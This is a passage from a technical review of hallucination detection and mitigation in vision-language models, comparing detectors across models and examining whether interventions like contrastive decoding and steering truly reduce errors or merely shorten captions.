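| Internal confidence | 78.6 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| Contextual Lens | 79.3 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| GLSim | 83.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| SVAR | 81.1 | 81.4 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| PAS | 84.0 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
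| Position | 83.4 | 83.2 | 88.5 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Normalised position | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 80.5 |

The second table shows AUPRC in percent, with hallucinations as the positives.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3VL-8B | InternVL2-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.1 | 22.8 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 18.3 | 15.1 | 21.4 |
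| Negative log-likelihood | 47.2 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 46.4 | 45.1 | 62.1 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Internal confidence | 57.5 | 50.4 | 73.1 | 38.2 | 43.5 | 25.6 | 48.1 |
| Contextual Lens | 55.5 | 53.6 | 64.1 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 19.2 | 43.4 |
| GLSim | 60.7 | 54.4 | 64.9 | 30.4 | 44.9 | 40.5 | 49.3 |
| SVAR | 51.9 | 49.3 | 68.7 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 33.7 | 50.4 |
| PAS | 56.5 | 51.4 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 39.8 | 31.1 | 48.7 |
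| Position | 54.7 | 50.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 27.2 | 45.5 |
| Normalised position | 59.8 | 56.3 | 67.9 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 29.7 | 49.0 |

SVAR, the best internal detector on average, has an AUROC 9.4 points above entropy but only 0.8 above normalised position. Position needs no tuning, whereas Chen and colleagues used 500 labelled images to choose layers and weights for most internal detectors, unless the original paper had already set them for that model. Normalised position requires the finished caption, but plain position doesn't, and its AUROC still averages 79.7%.

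The results differ between the older and newer models, which the averages don't show. On both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, no internal detector beats normalised position by more than half a point of AUROC. On Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, the best internal detector beats position by 3 to 8 points of AUROC and 7 to 11 points of AUPRC. The internal signals in these newer models probably contain information that position lacks.

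But the best detector varies by model. GLSim is the best on Gemma-4 and the worst on Qwen3VL, where even negative log-likelihood beats it. Contextual Lens is close to chance on Gemma-4, and internal confidence hardly improves on entropy for Qwen3VL. Someone with a new VLM would need labelled captions to know which internal detector to trust.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such failures come from the captions or the models by having one VLM write the caption and another score it. Whichever model wrote the caption, Contextual Lens did worst when Gemma-4 scored it, and GLSim did worst when Qwen3VL scored it. This suggests that the problem lies in how these two models represent images and words, though Chen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

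They also report that their main findings hold for Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, for Objects365, and for different prompts and repeated runs.

### Removing the earlier sentences

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS correlate strongly with a word's position in the output (rank correlation of at least 0.70). Internal confidence and the output-only scores correlate with it much less (at most 0.43). A strong correlation doesn't prove that a detector responds to position, because any accurate detector will give higher scores to late words if hallucinations come late.

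Chen and colleagues therefore changed the position of the words directly. They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later and computed the scores again after two different changes:

- They removed every complete sentence before the object, which moves the object to the start of the caption but also removes the context.
- They replaced those sentences with generic ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes most of the context but keeps the object in roughly the same place.

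A detector that responds only to position should give a lower risk score after the removal and nearly the same score after the replacement. If $\Delta$ is the average drop in the score, the share of the drop that comes from position is in effect

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}} - \Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}$$

If removal lowers the score by 1.0 and replacement lowers it by 0.3, position accounts for 70% of the drop. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the drop for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal confidence didn't change, because it uses only the image tokens and the object's name.

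The high shares for SVAR and PAS follow almost directly from how they work. PAS adds up the attention on earlier caption tokens, so deleting those tokens lowers it. SVAR measures attention on the image, which tends to rise when there are fewer other tokens to attend to. GLSim's share is more informative because it supports the suspicion that similarity between an object word and the prompt partly reflects how far apart they are in the sequence.

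The test measures how much a score changes with position in the caption, but not how much of the detector's accuracy comes from position. A score could rise steadily through the caption and still be higher for a hallucinated object than for a real one at the same point. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at matched positions would show how well the detector separates them without help from position. *HaloProbe*'s trained classifier kept most of its performance in such a test, but the seven detectors here may not.

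The output-only scores moved the other way. Without the earlier sentences, negative log-likelihood rose, which marked the objects as more suspect, and position accounted for about 46% of the increase. Chen and colleagues suggest that these scores measure how well a word fits its context. For example, "spoon" is easier to predict after a fork and a knife than at the start of a caption.

On the three newer models, the internal detectors depended less on position, which fits with their larger lead over the position baseline.

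### With a grey image in place of the photograph

A detector that checks the caption against the image should fail without the image. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing each photograph with a plain grey image, keeping the captions and their labels the same, and rerunning the detectors.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, internal confidence and both output-only scores fell to chance or below, while Contextual Lens and GLSim ended up slightly above chance. SVAR and PAS hardly changed, so the photograph adds almost nothing to their accuracy on these captions, even though both are supposed to measure whether the model is relying on the image.

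The output-only scores are more visually grounded than their low AUROC suggests, because the probability of a word already depends on the image even though the detector never reads the image tokens. This may also explain why some scores fall below chance. Without the photograph, a real but unexpected object becomes improbable while a hallucination that the text suggested remains probable, so the detector ranks the hallucination as more likely to be real.

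SVAR and PAS also kept most of their performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but SVAR's performance fell on Qwen3VL and Gemma-4, and PAS's fell on InternVL2. The same formula can therefore reflect the image in one VLM and mainly position in another.

### Hallucinations that the text alone predicts

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to divide hallucinations roughly by cause. They gave the model the grey image and the caption up to the hallucinated word. If the model still predicted that word, they classified the hallucination as language-based; otherwise, they classified it as image-sensitive. The image-sensitive group includes cases where the model mistook something in the image for the hallucinated object, but it may also include cases where the prediction changed only because a grey image is so unusual.

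On LLaVA-1.5-13B, every internal detector beat both output-only scores on language-based hallucinations, by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On image-sensitive hallucinations, the output-only scores matched the best internal detector and beat some others by up to 11 points. For Qwen3VL and InternVL2, the output-only scores beat all five internal detectors on image-sensitive hallucinations. The overall advantage of internal signals therefore comes from language-based hallucinations.

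The way the groups are formed probably explains part of this difference. The language-based group contains hallucinations where the word is the model's top prediction from the text alone. Such words tend to have a high probability in the original caption too, and output-only scores rate high-probability words as more likely to be correct. These scores therefore miss many of the errors in the language-based group. The image-sensitive group contains fewer errors of this kind.

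Still, the pattern makes sense. If a preceding "fork" makes "spoon" probable, the output probability alone can't show that the spoon is hallucinated. Internal confidence can, because it also reflects whether a spoon appears among the image tokens. But when the image tokens themselves are misleading, as with the papaya that decoded to "apple", internal confidence can't reveal the error. Entropy may still be high in that case, if the model's output probability was split between two words.

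Position also beat the output-only scores on language-based hallucinations, so success there doesn't show that a detector compares the word with the image.

### When the small objects come first

Position is a good predictor under ordinary prompts, probably because models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and small, doubtful ones later. Chen and colleagues asked the models to reverse this order, starting with the smallest or least obvious things in the image before describing the prominent ones. Someone designing a tool for visually impaired users might want such descriptions.

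LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in the new captions than in the original ones. To keep the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues scored only objects that appeared in both captions of the same image. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. Position did no better than the output-only scores, while internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim did better than both.

Changing the prompt can thus reverse the ranking of detectors found on ordinary captions. The drop for SVAR and PAS was also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but smaller on the three newer models. The prompt may have changed the order less in the newer models' captions, or their attention may contain information beyond position.

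### Combining the scores

Detectors that fail on different mentions may be more useful together. Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the scores from 5,000 COCO training images, starting with position and adding detectors in groups. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B on the 5,000 test images:

| Scores in the classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
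| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS add almost nothing to position, as expected from the previous tests. Each of the other groups adds 5 to 8 points, including the output-only scores, which are weak detectors individually. AUROC rises from 0.83 in the first row to 0.89 in the last. On Qwen3VL and Gemma-4, SVAR and PAS add more to position, and the output-only scores add less.

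The experiment lacks an important baseline, a classifier that combines only position, negative log-likelihood and entropy, which are all available without access to the model's weights. Such a classifier might do well, because position correlates only weakly with the other two scores. The experiment adds those two output-only scores last, so it shows how much they improve on internal signals but not the reverse. The 15-point gain from the first row to the fourth is over position alone.

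Trained internal classifiers can also do better than the untrained scores that Chen and colleagues studied. For example, *HaloProbe*'s full classifier beat position and repetition alone by 12 points of AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of that gain comes from output confidence, so it too is larger than the gain from access to the weights.

### Output-only detectors with more data or computation

Comparisons with entropy give trained probes an advantage, because only the probes are trained on labelled examples. In Zhang and colleagues' test on COCO captions, a plain hidden-state probe beat entropy by 13 points of AUROC. A classifier trained on output probabilities would be a fairer baseline. Chen and colleagues cite one that uses next-token probabilities, from *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues, 2025).

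Such a classifier could use the probability of every piece of the object's name, the entropy, and the gap between the two most probable words. It needs labelled captions but adds almost no computing time. Logistic regression already benefited from using both output-only scores alongside the internal ones, so comparing this classifier with a probe on the same labelled words would show more clearly what hidden states add.

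Another option is to ask the model about each object it mentioned. This uses only the model's "yes" or "no" answers, but requires a separate question for every object. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Park and Li measured 80.9% accuracy and 9.3 seconds per image for this method, compared with 83.6% and 1.8 seconds for GLSim.

They also used LLaVA-1.5-13B to judge captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. This took 9.3 seconds per image and was 78.6% accurate, about the same as calling every mention real. LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinates nearly as often as the model it was judging, so a stronger judge might do much better.

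Sampling methods generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. One of them, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups:

$$s_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of the probability in group $c$. Semantic entropy is 0 for the model split evenly between "sofa" and "couch", because both answers belong to the same group, and 0.69 for one split evenly between "sofa" and "bench". Unlike ordinary entropy, semantic entropy ignores uncertainty about wording. VL-Uncertainty, a 2024 method, also rephrases the prompt and alters the input in ways that preserve its meaning.

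Each sample requires a full generation. If one caption takes 1.6 seconds, as in Park and Li's test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, generating ten more one after another would take about 16 seconds, plus the time to compare their meanings. Running them in parallel is faster but needs more memory.

Long captions are also harder to check this way, because a caption can omit an object without denying that it's there. If a real cup and a hallucinated handbag each appear in two of ten captions, agreement between the captions can't distinguish them. And if the model mentions a nonexistent microwave in every caption because the scene is a kitchen, the captions will agree despite the error.

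Changing the image between runs works better on that kind of error. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' image-swapping test needs only the output scores of the object word. On MiniGPT-4, it did as well as any untrained internal detector in their comparison, but on LLaVA-1.5-7B it scored about 8 AUROC points below PAS. It also takes far more compute because it needs 80 extra runs per object word.

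## Whether the interventions remove errors or only content

An intervention can lower CHAIR without making the model any better at grounding its words in the image. The simplest way is to shorten the caption, because hallucinations tend to appear late in captions.

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has eight annotated objects and the model describes it in three sentences. The first names a refrigerator, an oven and a sink, all of which are there. The second correctly adds a table and a chair, but also a bottle that isn't there. The third adds a real bowl, a hallucinated cup and a hallucinated plant.

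| Caption ends after | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | CHAIR_I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third sentence | 9 | 3 | 33% | 75% |
| Second sentence | 6 | 1 | 17% | 63% |
| First sentence | 3 | 0 | 0% | 38% |

The score improves to perfect, although the model would have made exactly the same errors if it had continued.

A caption can also keep its length but name fewer objects, or repeat the ones most likely to be correct. CHAIR_I counts every mention of an object, so naming each of the full caption's six real objects twice would lower its score from 33% to 20% with the same three errors.

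On yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is a change in how readily the model answers "yes". Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of present objects and 30% of absent ones, for an accuracy of 80%. If an intervention lowers these rates to 80% and 10%, accuracy rises to 85%. The model may have the same evidence as before and only need more of it to answer "yes".

### Letting the unmodified model stop early

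In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) measured what share of an improvement early stopping can reproduce. Lee tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that their developers had trained to prefer captions with fewer hallucinations. The study didn't test edits to internal representations, but the same comparison would work for any intervention.

Lee adds a constant $b$ to the unmodified model's score for ending the caption. With greedy decoding, the words stay the same and the caption ends at the first step where

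$$\log p_t(\text{end}) + b \ge \max_{w \ne \text{end}} \log p_t(w)$$

One run of the model is therefore enough to work out the captions for every positive value of $b$. Lee chooses the value at which the unmodified model has the same recall as the trained one. With $H_0$ for the unmodified model's CHAIR_I, $H$ for the trained model's, and $H_{\text{stop}}$ for the unmodified model's after early stopping, the share of the improvement that stopping reproduces is

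$$s = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{stop}}}{H_0 - H}$$

One of the trained models, RLAIF-V, lowered CHAIR_I from 14.4% to 3.4%, but recall fell from 80.5% to 68.4%. When the unmodified LLaVA stopped early enough to match that recall, its CHAIR_I was about 7.7%, so stopping early reproduced 61% of the improvement. It reproduced 77% of the improvement for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On another 500 images, the shares for the three models were 58%, 61% and 74%, in the same order. The fourth model improved too little for a clear result.

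Matching caption length would have missed most of this loss. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the unmodified model's (93 words against 90), but they named an average of 2.2 types of object instead of 3.2. Forcing the three models to write more recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost recall on COCO, because at least 94% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption.

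Lee also tried to restore the missing objects by adding, for each image, objects that only the unmodified model had named with high confidence. For CHAIR-DPO, this raised recall from 64.6% to 79.5%, but it also raised the share of distinct objects that were hallucinated from 7.6% to 25.0%, nearly the unmodified model's 26.9%. Output confidence is a weak detector of hallucination, so a better detector might restore the same objects with fewer errors.

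### Coverage on AMBER

Wang and colleagues report coverage for several interventions on AMBER, whose CHAIR score is similar to CHAIR_I. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. DeCo corrects the final word scores using an earlier layer. The last column compares each method with the same kind of decoding without the method.

| Method | Decoding | CHAIR | Coverage | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
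| None | greedy | 6.9% | 51.0% | – |
| None | beam search | 7.8% | 49.7% | – |
| OPERA | beam search | 6.8% | 47.3% | −2.4 |
| DeCo | beam search | 6.6% | 46.4% | −3.3 |
| Jiang, Chen and colleagues | greedy | 3.5% | 50.2% | −0.8 |
| PAI | greedy | 4.2% | 50.7% | −0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | greedy | 2.8% | 51.2% | +0.2 |

OPERA's coverage was 3.7 points lower than that of greedy decoding, with beam search accounting for 1.3 of those points. On LLaVA-1.5-13B and Shikra, OPERA's coverage was 0.3 points higher than that of beam search alone.

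Lee's results can be used to check whether early stopping could explain these scores. On AMBER, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR score of about 6.6% when it stopped at a coverage of 50.0%, and 4.7% when it stopped at 46.6%. The three methods that used greedy decoding did much better than early stopping, scoring between 2.8% and 4.2% with a coverage above 50%. OPERA and DeCo did worse. At DeCo's coverage, ending LLaVA's ordinary captions sooner would apparently produce fewer hallucinations than using DeCo. The two studies used slightly different prompts, but their results for unmodified LLaVA are close enough to make the comparison useful.

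### Stronger edits and shorter captions

The attention methods keep this advantage only at moderate strengths. Jiang, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of their attention boost as LLaVA-1.5-7B captioned COCO images. The last column estimates recall from F1, treating CHAIR_I as the share of mentioned objects that are wrong.

| α | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
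| No boost | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 41.6% | 11.5% | 78.1% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 49.3% | 33% |

Up to $\alpha = 0.4$, the boost removed errors with almost no loss of real objects. The recommended setting, 0.5, gave a low CHAIR_S of 25% but lost about a tenth of the real objects. Lee's figures suggest that early stopping would cut CHAIR_I by about a third for the same relative loss of recall, whereas the boost cut it by more than half. Some of the improvement at 0.5 therefore probably comes from removing errors rather than only content. At 0.6, CHAIR_S was nearly perfect, but the boost lost half the real objects.

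The case is weaker for the fine-tuned attention heads of Sandhu and colleagues, who tested their method with fixed limits on caption length:

| Limit | CHAIR_S, unmodified | Words, unmodified | CHAIR_S, with method | Words, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 28.0% | 50 | 21.5% | 28 |
| 128 tokens | 51.3% | 84 | 21.5% | 44 |

Sandhu and colleagues argue that the effect isn't just truncation, because it persists at each limit and grows with longer captions. But it would also grow if the fine-tuned model stopped on its own while the unmodified model kept writing. Lowering the unmodified model's limit from 128 to 64 tokens achieved 78% of the method's reduction at 128 tokens, and the resulting captions were still longer than the fine-tuned model's. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison at fully matched length is missing.

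### Contrastive decoding and the shift towards "yes"

The most thorough criticism of this kind concerns contrastive decoding, which changes the output scores rather than the hidden states. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), for example, runs the model on the original image and a noisy copy, then combines the word scores:

$$z' = (1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{clean}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{noisy}}$$

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model on the original image and on a noisy copy, then subtracts the second set of word scores from the first. The noise should make the model rely on patterns learned in training, so the subtraction should lower the scores of hallucinated words. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that VCD and similar methods improve scores on the POPE benchmark for other reasons.

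One is a shift towards "yes". LLaVA mostly answers "no" when given a noisy image, so subtracting its scores for that image makes "yes" more likely, whether or not the object is there. Yin, Si and Wang compared VCD with a sham method that answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The rates in the last two columns are calculated from their accuracy figures and overall shares of "yes" answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

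| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 76% | 2% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 85% | 8% |
| COCO, random | Sham method | 89.6% | 84% | 5% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 85% | 23% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 91% | 35% |

On COCO, LLaVA answered "no" too often, so the shift toward "yes" raised accuracy even though false "yes" answers nearly quadrupled. On GQA, where it already answered "yes" slightly too often, the same shift lowered accuracy. The sham method beat visual contrastive decoding (VCD) without using any additional information from the image.

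The other reason is a weak baseline. These methods exclude words whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. If "no" has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, a fraction of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 9.1% and excludes "yes". Sampling then always gives "no", as greedy decoding would. Many published gains come from comparing this restricted sampling with ordinary sampling. When Yin, Si and Wang used greedy decoding for both, VCD raised LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 21.6% to 25.4%.

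*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the correction depends on whether the model is hallucinating. For POPE questions that LLaVA answered with "yes", the paper measures how far VCD moved the score of "yes" relative to "no". The average shift was +3.3 for hallucinated answers and +3.6 for correct ones, so on average VCD made "yes" more likely in both cases. Adding one constant to every "yes" score gave higher accuracy than any of the three contrastive methods tested.

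One captioning experiment replaced VCD's correction with random noise of similar size and kept the rule that excludes improbable words. CHAIR_S was 57.2% with VCD, 51.4% with noise and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also did best on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. But in Wang and colleagues' AMBER test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD had a lower CHAIR score than greedy decoding (6.4% against 6.9%) and higher coverage (52.1% against 51.0%).

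### How far this criticism applies to internal edits

It applies directly to the second step of PAI, which uses the same formula but with no image instead of a noisy one, though that step seems to contribute little to PAI's results.

Some steering methods also shift answers towards "yes". In Wu and colleagues' test, REVIS raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on the three sets of COCO questions from 85.6% to 86.7%. The best constant in Bendre and colleagues' experiment raised it from 85.5% to 86.9%, so REVIS's gain on these questions isn't evidence that the model recognises objects better. VLI's result on the same model is harder to explain as a shift towards one answer, because false "yes" answers fell sharply while correct "yes" answers hardly changed. A shift towards "no" would normally reduce both.

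Weak baselines may explain other POPE gains. On the adversarial COCO questions, DMAS raised LLaVA's accuracy from about 79% to 83%, and HIRE from about 80% to 84%. But unmodified LLaVA with greedy decoding scored 83.6% in tests by Yin, Si and Wang and 83.2% in tests by Wu and colleagues. The lower baselines probably come from sampling, although different question wording could also lower them. Contrastive Neuron Steering ended at 79.2%, below both greedy results. The method based on causal tracing exceeded them, at 85.2%.

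This objection applies less to most caption results. The steering methods that lowered LLaVA's CHAIR_S to about 30% started from 51 to 54%, close to what greedy decoding gives, so a switch from sampling to greedy decoding can't explain their gains. Contrastive Neuron Steering is again the exception, because it lowered CHAIR_S by 3.9 points with sampling, less than the 7.4 points that Bendre and colleagues got by switching from sampling to greedy decoding.

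ProjectAway also removes hallucinated objects far more often than real ones, which contrastive decoding does not. This is good but not conclusive evidence that ProjectAway acts selectively. A uniform change in the output scores could produce the same difference, but only if hallucinated words were already much closer to being replaced. DARE's finding that the true word usually ranks close behind the hallucinated one makes that possible.

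### Effects on other abilities

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) argues that existing steering methods reduce hallucination but also change how the model writes, because their directions mix several properties. Wu and colleagues' results for VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit this claim. The large drop on MM-Vet was uneven, with the text generation score falling from 59.0 to 37.8 and the knowledge score from 58.6 to 39.9, while the mathematics score rose slightly. The total score on MME fell from 2,328 to 2,084.

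REVIS avoided this damage. The model scored 72.2 on MM-Vet with REVIS, compared with 70.2 without it. This small gain doesn't show that general ability improved, because the score varied between 69.5 and 73.1 depending on the steering strength. On MMMU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy rose slightly for both the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

General benchmarks are a useful check for broad damage, but they test question answering. A model could score as well on them as it did before the intervention and still leave the less obvious objects out of its captions.

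### What a successful edit proves

If editing the image tokens removes a hallucinated bench, those tokens can influence whether the model writes "bench", but they didn't necessarily cause the error.

Some hallucinations persist when a grey image replaces the photograph, so they may not come from a false perception. Editing the image tokens could still remove them by suppressing the word. The studies have not established this inference, but it fits ProjectAway's setting for LLaVA, $\alpha = 3.5$, which turns matching image tokens away from the word's representation.

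One test would be to divide hallucinations by whether they still occur with the grey image, then apply ProjectAway to each group with $\alpha = 1$, which only erases the match, and with $\alpha = 3.5$, which reverses it. If erasing removed errors that depend on the image, but only reversal removed those that come from the text, the two effects would be distinct. If erasing worked equally well for both groups, the inference would probably be wrong.

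Other controls would show how much of an effect depends on the chosen direction. The most basic is subtracting a random direction of equal size. If that removed 40% of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions, the object's own vector would account for only about half of the 86% that ProjectAway removes. The main experiments on ProjectAway, REVIS and SSL don't include this control. Dr. No includes random SAE features, which had almost no effect, but it concerns abstention rather than captions. Fine-tuning random heads, a similar control used by Sandhu and colleagues, also had no benefit. In Bendre and colleagues' experiments, however, random noise did at least as well as the contrastive methods.

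A random direction may be too weak a control, since it probably doesn't resemble any word. A stricter control would be to subtract the vector of an unrelated object, such as "giraffe" in a street scene with a hallucinated bench. If this removed the bench as often as subtracting the "bench" vector does, the edit would be suppressing object names in general. In the closest existing test, ProjectAway erased real objects and the number of hallucinations rose. That is evidence against general suppression, but the erased objects were all part of the scene, so the test doesn't show what subtracting an unrelated vector would do.

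The last control is to compare captions at equal length and, more importantly, equal coverage. Lee did this for trained models, and the same calculation for the edits in this literature would need only one additional run of the unmodified model. This control matters less when coverage doesn't fall. HIRE raised coverage and the causal-tracing method raised recall, so early stopping can't explain either result.
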